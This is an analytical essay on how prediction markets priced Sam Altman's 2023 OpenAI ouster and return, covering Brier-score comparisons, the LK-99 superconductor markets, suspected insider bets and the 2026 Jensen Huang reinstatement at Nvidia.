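A smaller market covered an entire narrative. Manifold's *Is the "Game of Thrones" theory of what happened at OpenAI* links to a Reddit comment that portrays the directors as shrewd tacticians who achieved their aims. It resolves on whether the comment's "general impression" is correct, even if a few minor details are wrong. With 18 traders, it stood at 26%. The rules don't cover the quite likely case in which the directors planned well and still lost.

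### Whether the firing reduced AI risk

Jonas Vollmer's Manifold question, *In a year, will we think that Sam Altman leaving OpenAI reduced*, was harder to settle than any of these because it depended on what would have happened if the board had not fired Altman. It drew 526 traders and Ṁ200,000. Vollmer planned to poll people he trusted on the subject, with the options "reduced" and "increased", and follow the majority. He later clarified that the poll would cover the whole chain of events that followed the board's decision, so Altman's return would not cancel the question.

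One trader asked who these trustworthy people were. Vollmer replied that he might survey people at Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, "or something like that". Another trader, who seemed pessimistic about the firing, pointed out that this didn't help much without knowing whom Vollmer would ask. A third asked whether "AI risk" meant human extinction or included everyday harms, since the firing could have reduced one and increased the other. Someone answered that the phrase almost always meant catastrophe on Manifold, but this was a guess about usage, and Vollmer's rules didn't specify that meaning.

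Traders disagreed most about what would have happened if the board had not acted when it did. Some thought it could have waited and prepared a better case against Altman, or imposed a milder penalty, and that its actual timing had strengthened him and turned much of the technology industry against people worried about AI safety. Others thought the board was losing control anyway, and that the public fight had at least drawn regulators' attention to how little power the board had. Alexander found the first, more pessimistic case stronger, but he could imagine Vollmer comparing events with a world in which Altman had taken over the board completely, and deciding that risk had fallen.

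A poll can settle a question whose answer can't be observed, but the price then was the chance that most of Vollmer's respondents would choose "reduced", which can be far from the chance that risk really fell. If he polled 25 people and each independently had a 40% chance of choosing "reduced", a majority would do so only about 15% of the time. A low price could therefore reflect a fairly even split among the experts. Vollmer's two options also gave no choice to anyone who thought the firing had made no difference.

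The price was about 31% at one point, and in the spring of 2024 one trader was willing to buy Yes only up to 15%. In the second half of 2024 the price was 20% and the question was still open. The 20% is the traders' forecast of Vollmer's poll, and the market's page shows no poll result.

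## What was later claimed for these markets, 2023 to 2026

On Wednesday 22 November 2023, hours after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, Kalshi published a post praising its traders. The company wrote that many people would see his return as "a stunning reversal of fortune", but that on Kalshi it had been "a foregone conclusion". It said traders had been bullish "from the start", apart from a few brief dips.

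Kalshi's prices don't support this. Anyone who thought the result was certain could have bought at about 60 cents, the usual price on Monday evening and Tuesday morning, and made a 67% profit within two days. If many traders had thought so, their buying would have pushed the price close to a dollar. Even the last price before the agreement, 76 cents, implied about a one-in-four chance that Altman would not be the next permanent chief executive.

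"From the start" meant from Monday afternoon, when Kalshi opened its contract. Kalshi therefore had no market on the earlier night when Altman's return looked least likely and Polymarket traders put the chance at 10%.

The post's other examples were easier to predict. At 10 a.m. on Wednesday, Kalshi's traders strongly expected Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley to leave the board, gave Ilya Sutskever roughly an 80% chance of leaving and gave Adam D'Angelo at most 17%. The traders favored the correct outcome in all four cases, but OpenAI had already announced that D'Angelo was staying.

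Kalshi had a reason to advertise. The CFTC had refused to let it list contracts on elections, and Kalshi was suing to reverse the decision, as Scott Alexander noted in *Multiple Alt-ernatives*. Altman had written to the CFTC in support of a Kalshi contract on which party would control Congress.

Alexander is enthusiastic about prediction markets, but he was more restrained about this episode, praising one Manifold graph and criticising the "why" questions. CoinDesk stated flatly in a photo caption that prediction markets "generate more accurate forecasts than other methods". The caption ran on Tuesday, before the outcome was known, above a story about how often Polymarket's traders had changed their minds. The story gave little support for this general claim.

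By 2026, advocates of prediction markets could cite better-known successes than Altman's return. *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang's odds of returning at 11%* (Grigera Naón, 2026) based its case for the markets mainly on the 2024 US presidential election, which traders had called more accurately than the polls. It did not mention Altman's return.

### What one outcome can show

How accurate the traders of November 2023 look depends on which hour's price is used. The table gives the Brier scores of three prices from that week (lower is better).

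| Chance of a return | Site and time | Score, since he returned | Score if he had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Polymarket, early Monday | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 55% | Polymarket, early Tuesday | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 76% | Kalshi, close on Tuesday | 0.06 | 0.58 |

Both the 76% an admirer might quote and the 10% a critic might quote were real prices. A constant forecast of 50% would have been slightly less accurate than Polymarket's traders were early on Tuesday, and far more accurate than they were a day earlier.

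A good score in one case can also come from a bad forecast. Suppose the true chance of the event is *q*. Over many such cases, a forecast of *p* earns an average score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error, and the second is luck, which no forecaster can remove. If Altman's return had a 50% chance, a forecast of 50% would score 0.25 on average and a forecast of 76% about 0.32. But Altman did return, so in this one case the overconfident forecast of 76% scored 0.06 and the accurate forecast of 50% scored 0.25.

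Comparing two sites at the same hour avoids the choice of hour but gives very little evidence. Early on Tuesday, Kalshi's traders gave Altman about a 60% chance of returning, and Polymarket's gave him 55%. If one of these figures was the true chance, and each was equally likely to be, Altman's return would raise the probability that Kalshi's was right from 50% to 60/(60 + 55), or about 52%. This calculation also ignores the differences between the two contracts' rules.

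Testing calibration, such as whether events priced at 60% happen about 60% of the time rather than 50%, takes roughly 100 independent questions. With that many, chance alone would typically shift the observed frequency by about five percentage points, so a ten-point difference would start to stand out. The other OpenAI contracts from that week don't provide enough independent questions, because a single agreement decided most of them.

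### The superconductor markets of August 2023

The same sites had a much less flattering result three months before the firing. Researchers had claimed that a material called LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor, which would have been a major discovery, but the claim was wrong. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) that prices on whether the claim would hold up had reached the 40s on Manifold, and the 40s to 50s on Polymarket and Kalshi, before falling to between 5 and 10.

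Alexander decided that traders had been "dumb", and had not simply weighed the evidence available at the time. The best physicists he knew had been very sceptical throughout, so he thought the prices had followed media excitement instead of expert opinion. On Manifold, the largest bettors against the claim included record holders from the site's leaderboard and a superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. He recognised nobody of that standing among the largest bettors in favour.

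He first suspected that play money had made Manifold's traders careless, but the real-money sites had reached much the same prices. He concluded that well-informed traders hadn't bet enough money to outweigh people who wanted to bet on something exciting. He had bet against the claim and made only about $30 in real money, partly because it took too long to get funds into his Kalshi account. In his view, a prediction market is generally either accurate or an easy way to make money, and this had been the second kind.

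A price of 45% on an event that doesn't happen scores 0.45², or about 0.20, the same as Polymarket's 55% on Altman. The case against the LK-99 traders therefore rests on what experts were saying at the time and on who was betting which way. That is much better evidence than the outcome, though it depends on one writer's circle of physicists. For Altman, the people closest to being experts were in the negotiations, and Kalshi's rules barred them from trading.

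### Suspected insiders

In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff about the dismissal in an internal message. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. Slashdot has a long extract from the Wired report.

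Wired also cited an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. Anyone can follow a Polymarket account on the blockchain without knowing who owns it. Unusual Whales looked at each account's age, trading history and amount staked, among other things, and flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. In one case, two days after the board removed Altman, somebody used a new account to place a large bet on his return, made more than $16,000 and never bet again. No evidence connects that account to the dismissed employee.

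The pattern is what one would expect from an insider, who has one secret to use and reasons not to use a familiar account. It is also what one would expect from a newcomer who read about OpenAI on the front page, opened an account to bet on it and then lost interest. How much the pattern should raise suspicion depends on how common insiders are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one trader in a hundred was an insider, that 80% of insiders would trade this way and that 5% of everyone else would too. The chance that an account with this pattern belonged to an insider would then be

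(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%.

That would justify an investigation, but the account would still probably be innocent. A fair test would also count the new accounts that bet large sums on OpenAI events and lost. If there were many, the winners would seem more likely to have been lucky.

The date is another reason for doubt. Two days after the firing was Sunday 19 November, when nobody knew the outcome. An insider could have had useful knowledge of how the talks were going, but newspapers were also reporting on them. The profit doesn't show how confident the trader was either. Making $16,000 would have required a stake of about $1,800 at 10 cents a share, or $16,000 at 50 cents.

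Unusual Whales had a stronger case about OpenAI's web browser. In the 40 hours before its launch, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a combined $309,486 on the right outcome. Matt Saincome, the chief executive of Unusual Whales, called the clustering "the tell". OpenAI's staff could know the launch date in advance, and 13 newcomers making the same bet at once are harder to explain by chance than one.

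#### Whether insider trades are harmful

Some people in the industry have defended such trades. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, as saying he liked that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". The argument is that somebody who knows a return is likely will buy Yes at 10 cents and push the price up, giving everyone who sees it, including people who never bet, a better estimate.

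The insider's profit comes from the other traders. If this happens often enough, people without inside knowledge will stop trading or insist on better prices, and the market will shrink. Insiders also have a reason to reveal as little as possible, since moving the price makes their next share more expensive.

If the account from November 2023 did belong to an insider, other people learned very little from its bet. Polymarket's price still fell to 10 cents that night. It might have fallen further without the bet, but nobody looking at the price would have guessed that Altman was on his way back.

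*Big Players ravage prediction markets* (Koppl 2026), a commentary written with the economist Steve Hanke, objected instead that some traders can decide the event they are betting on. Prices can be informative about a hurricane, because no trader can steer one, but a Federal Reserve official could bet on interest rates. Ordinary traders then do better by guessing what the official wants than by studying the economy. Boardroom contracts are especially exposed to this problem. Four directors were enough to remove Altman, and any of them could have bet on what they were about to do.

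Regulators and the sites have become less tolerant of insider trading. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, wrote in September 2026 that prediction markets were "rife with insider trading", according to Koppl. Gizmodo reports that Kalshi banned two people over insider trading, including a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast, in the same week that the OpenAI dismissal became public. A month earlier, Israel had indicted two people accused of betting with privileged military information. Gizmodo suspected that the sites had changed their tone for commercial reasons, since they were trying to win corporate partners.

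### Nvidia, November 2026

About three years after Altman's firing, traders had another chief executive's return to bet on. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, acknowledged an extramarital affair on 8 November 2026, and questions about national security followed. The next day, Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is likely to keep his job for now* that early betting favoured him. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia announced on 23 November that its board had reinstated him.

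On the evening before the announcement, Ian Buck, an Nvidia insider, was the favourite in Polymarket's contract on the next chief executive at roughly 13%, with Huang at about 11%. Huang's price rose to about 19% early on Monday, then jumped to 97% when Nvidia confirmed the news. The table compares this with 2023. Its 2026 volume for Kalshi comes from a newsletter, *Someone could pocket $261,000 on a Kalshi bet on Huang's Return* (Shalev, 2026), and the other 2026 figures come from Grigera Naón.

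| | Altman, 2023 | Huang, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket volume | About $367,000 | More than $11 million |
| Kalshi volume | $72,692 | $52.5 million |
| Time from departure to announced return | 4 days | 11 days |
| Polymarket price on the Sunday night | 10% | About 11% |
| Last reported price before the announcement | 76% (Kalshi) | About 19% (Polymarket) |
| Polymarket price soon after it | About 98% | 97% |

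Polymarket's volume was about 30 times larger than in 2023 and Kalshi's about 700 times larger, though these totals include trading after the announcement. The forecast was no better despite the higher volume. The last price before the announcement scores 0.66 for Huang, compared with 0.06 for Altman.

Differences in public information probably explain most of this. In 2023 the Sunday-night price had two days to recover, while reporters described the negotiations and hundreds of employees signed a threat to leave. According to Nvidia's filing, Huang was reinstated on Sunday 22 November, the same day his price stood at 11%. The clearest public sign came that night, when President Donald Trump called for Huang's reinstatement on Truth Social. Traders hadn't expected that either, and on Kalshi they had given it a 20% chance of happening before December.

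Trump told CNBC on Monday that he had persuaded Nvidia's board the day before. If so, the outcome depended largely on one person outside the board, the situation Koppl had warned about two months earlier.

Grigera Naón concluded that the Nvidia prices had weakened the case for prediction markets, and listed other recent misses, including two upsets in the US midterm elections and Brazil's presidential runoff. This repeats Kalshi's 2023 mistake in the opposite direction. A favourite at 13% should lose 87% of the time, and traders who price dozens of elections will get some wrong even if they are perfectly calibrated. The Nvidia prices were uninformative, but they showed that traders were far from confident in any candidate.

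#### The well-timed bets

Nvidia's filing became public at 8:57 a.m. Eastern on Monday, which separates trading before and after the news more clearly than anything available for 2023. Shalev found that buyers put $517,036 into Kalshi's Huang contract between Friday's close and 8:55 on Monday, and the price rose from about 11 to about 17 cents. It then went to 100, so only about 7% of the total rise came before the filing. Polymarket's price rose from 11% on Sunday evening to 19% early on Monday, about 9% of its total rise to 97%. If insiders were buying, their trades gave other people very little warning, and some of the early rise was presumably a response to Trump's post.

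Several of the early bets were very well timed. According to Shalev, somebody bought 300,000 Huang contracts on Kalshi within one second at 4:10 p.m. on Sunday, for $39,000. The contracts later paid out $300,000. Shalev argued that only people around Trump or the board could have known on Sunday what was coming. But buying at 13 cents made sense for anyone who thought Huang's chance was better than 13%.

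Bubblemaps, a company that analyses blockchain data, flagged 16 newly funded Polymarket accounts that had together made about $350,000. The Defiant's *Bubblemaps Flags Bets Ahead of Huang's Nvidia Return* (2026) notes that public records confirm individual bets but do not show that the bettors had inside information. Raw Story's *'Time to shut them down'* (2026), quoting *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that the accounts bet only on Nvidia and started within minutes of receiving money. Five received it on 16 November, and the other 11 on the morning of the announcement. Shortly after 2 a.m. that day, one account began buying shares at 3 cents each in a contract on Huang's return by the end of November.

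The two groups raise different suspicions. On 16 November the board was still six days from its decision, so the owners of the first five accounts could at most have known that a return was under discussion. By the early hours of the 23rd the board had made its decision but kept it secret, so the decision itself could have leaked. But Trump's post was also public by then, and 3 cents was a low price for anyone who thought Nvidia's board would listen to him.

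At least one large winner has said he relied on public information. Edwin Dorsey, a former hedge fund worker, won more than $900,000 on Kalshi in November, according to CBS News' *Kalshi trader won $927,000 predicting Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia* (2026). *Edwin Dorsey Kalshi Nvidia Profits* (Haines, 2026) reports that Dorsey said he had studied photographs from a corporate meeting about Huang's removal and followed television interviews with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He was also an established trader, with profits of nearly $2 million on the site, according to Hindustan Times' *Kalshi trader 'Kenobi' makes nearly $2 million, scores $928K from Nvidia bet* (2026). None of these reports connects him with any flagged account.

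On 24 November the watchdog group Public Citizen called for an investigation. It pointed to an account that had been idle for almost a year. The owner then bet roughly $18,000 that Nvidia would not announce a successor to Huang by the end of the year, and cashed out for more than $128,000. Robert Weissman, the group's co-president, accepted that there was "no way to know" from the bets alone whether anyone had used inside information, and that the winners might have been lucky. He still wanted the sites shut down or, failing that, much stronger rules against insider dealing. The CFTC, by contrast, had taken legal action against states that tried to restrict the sites.
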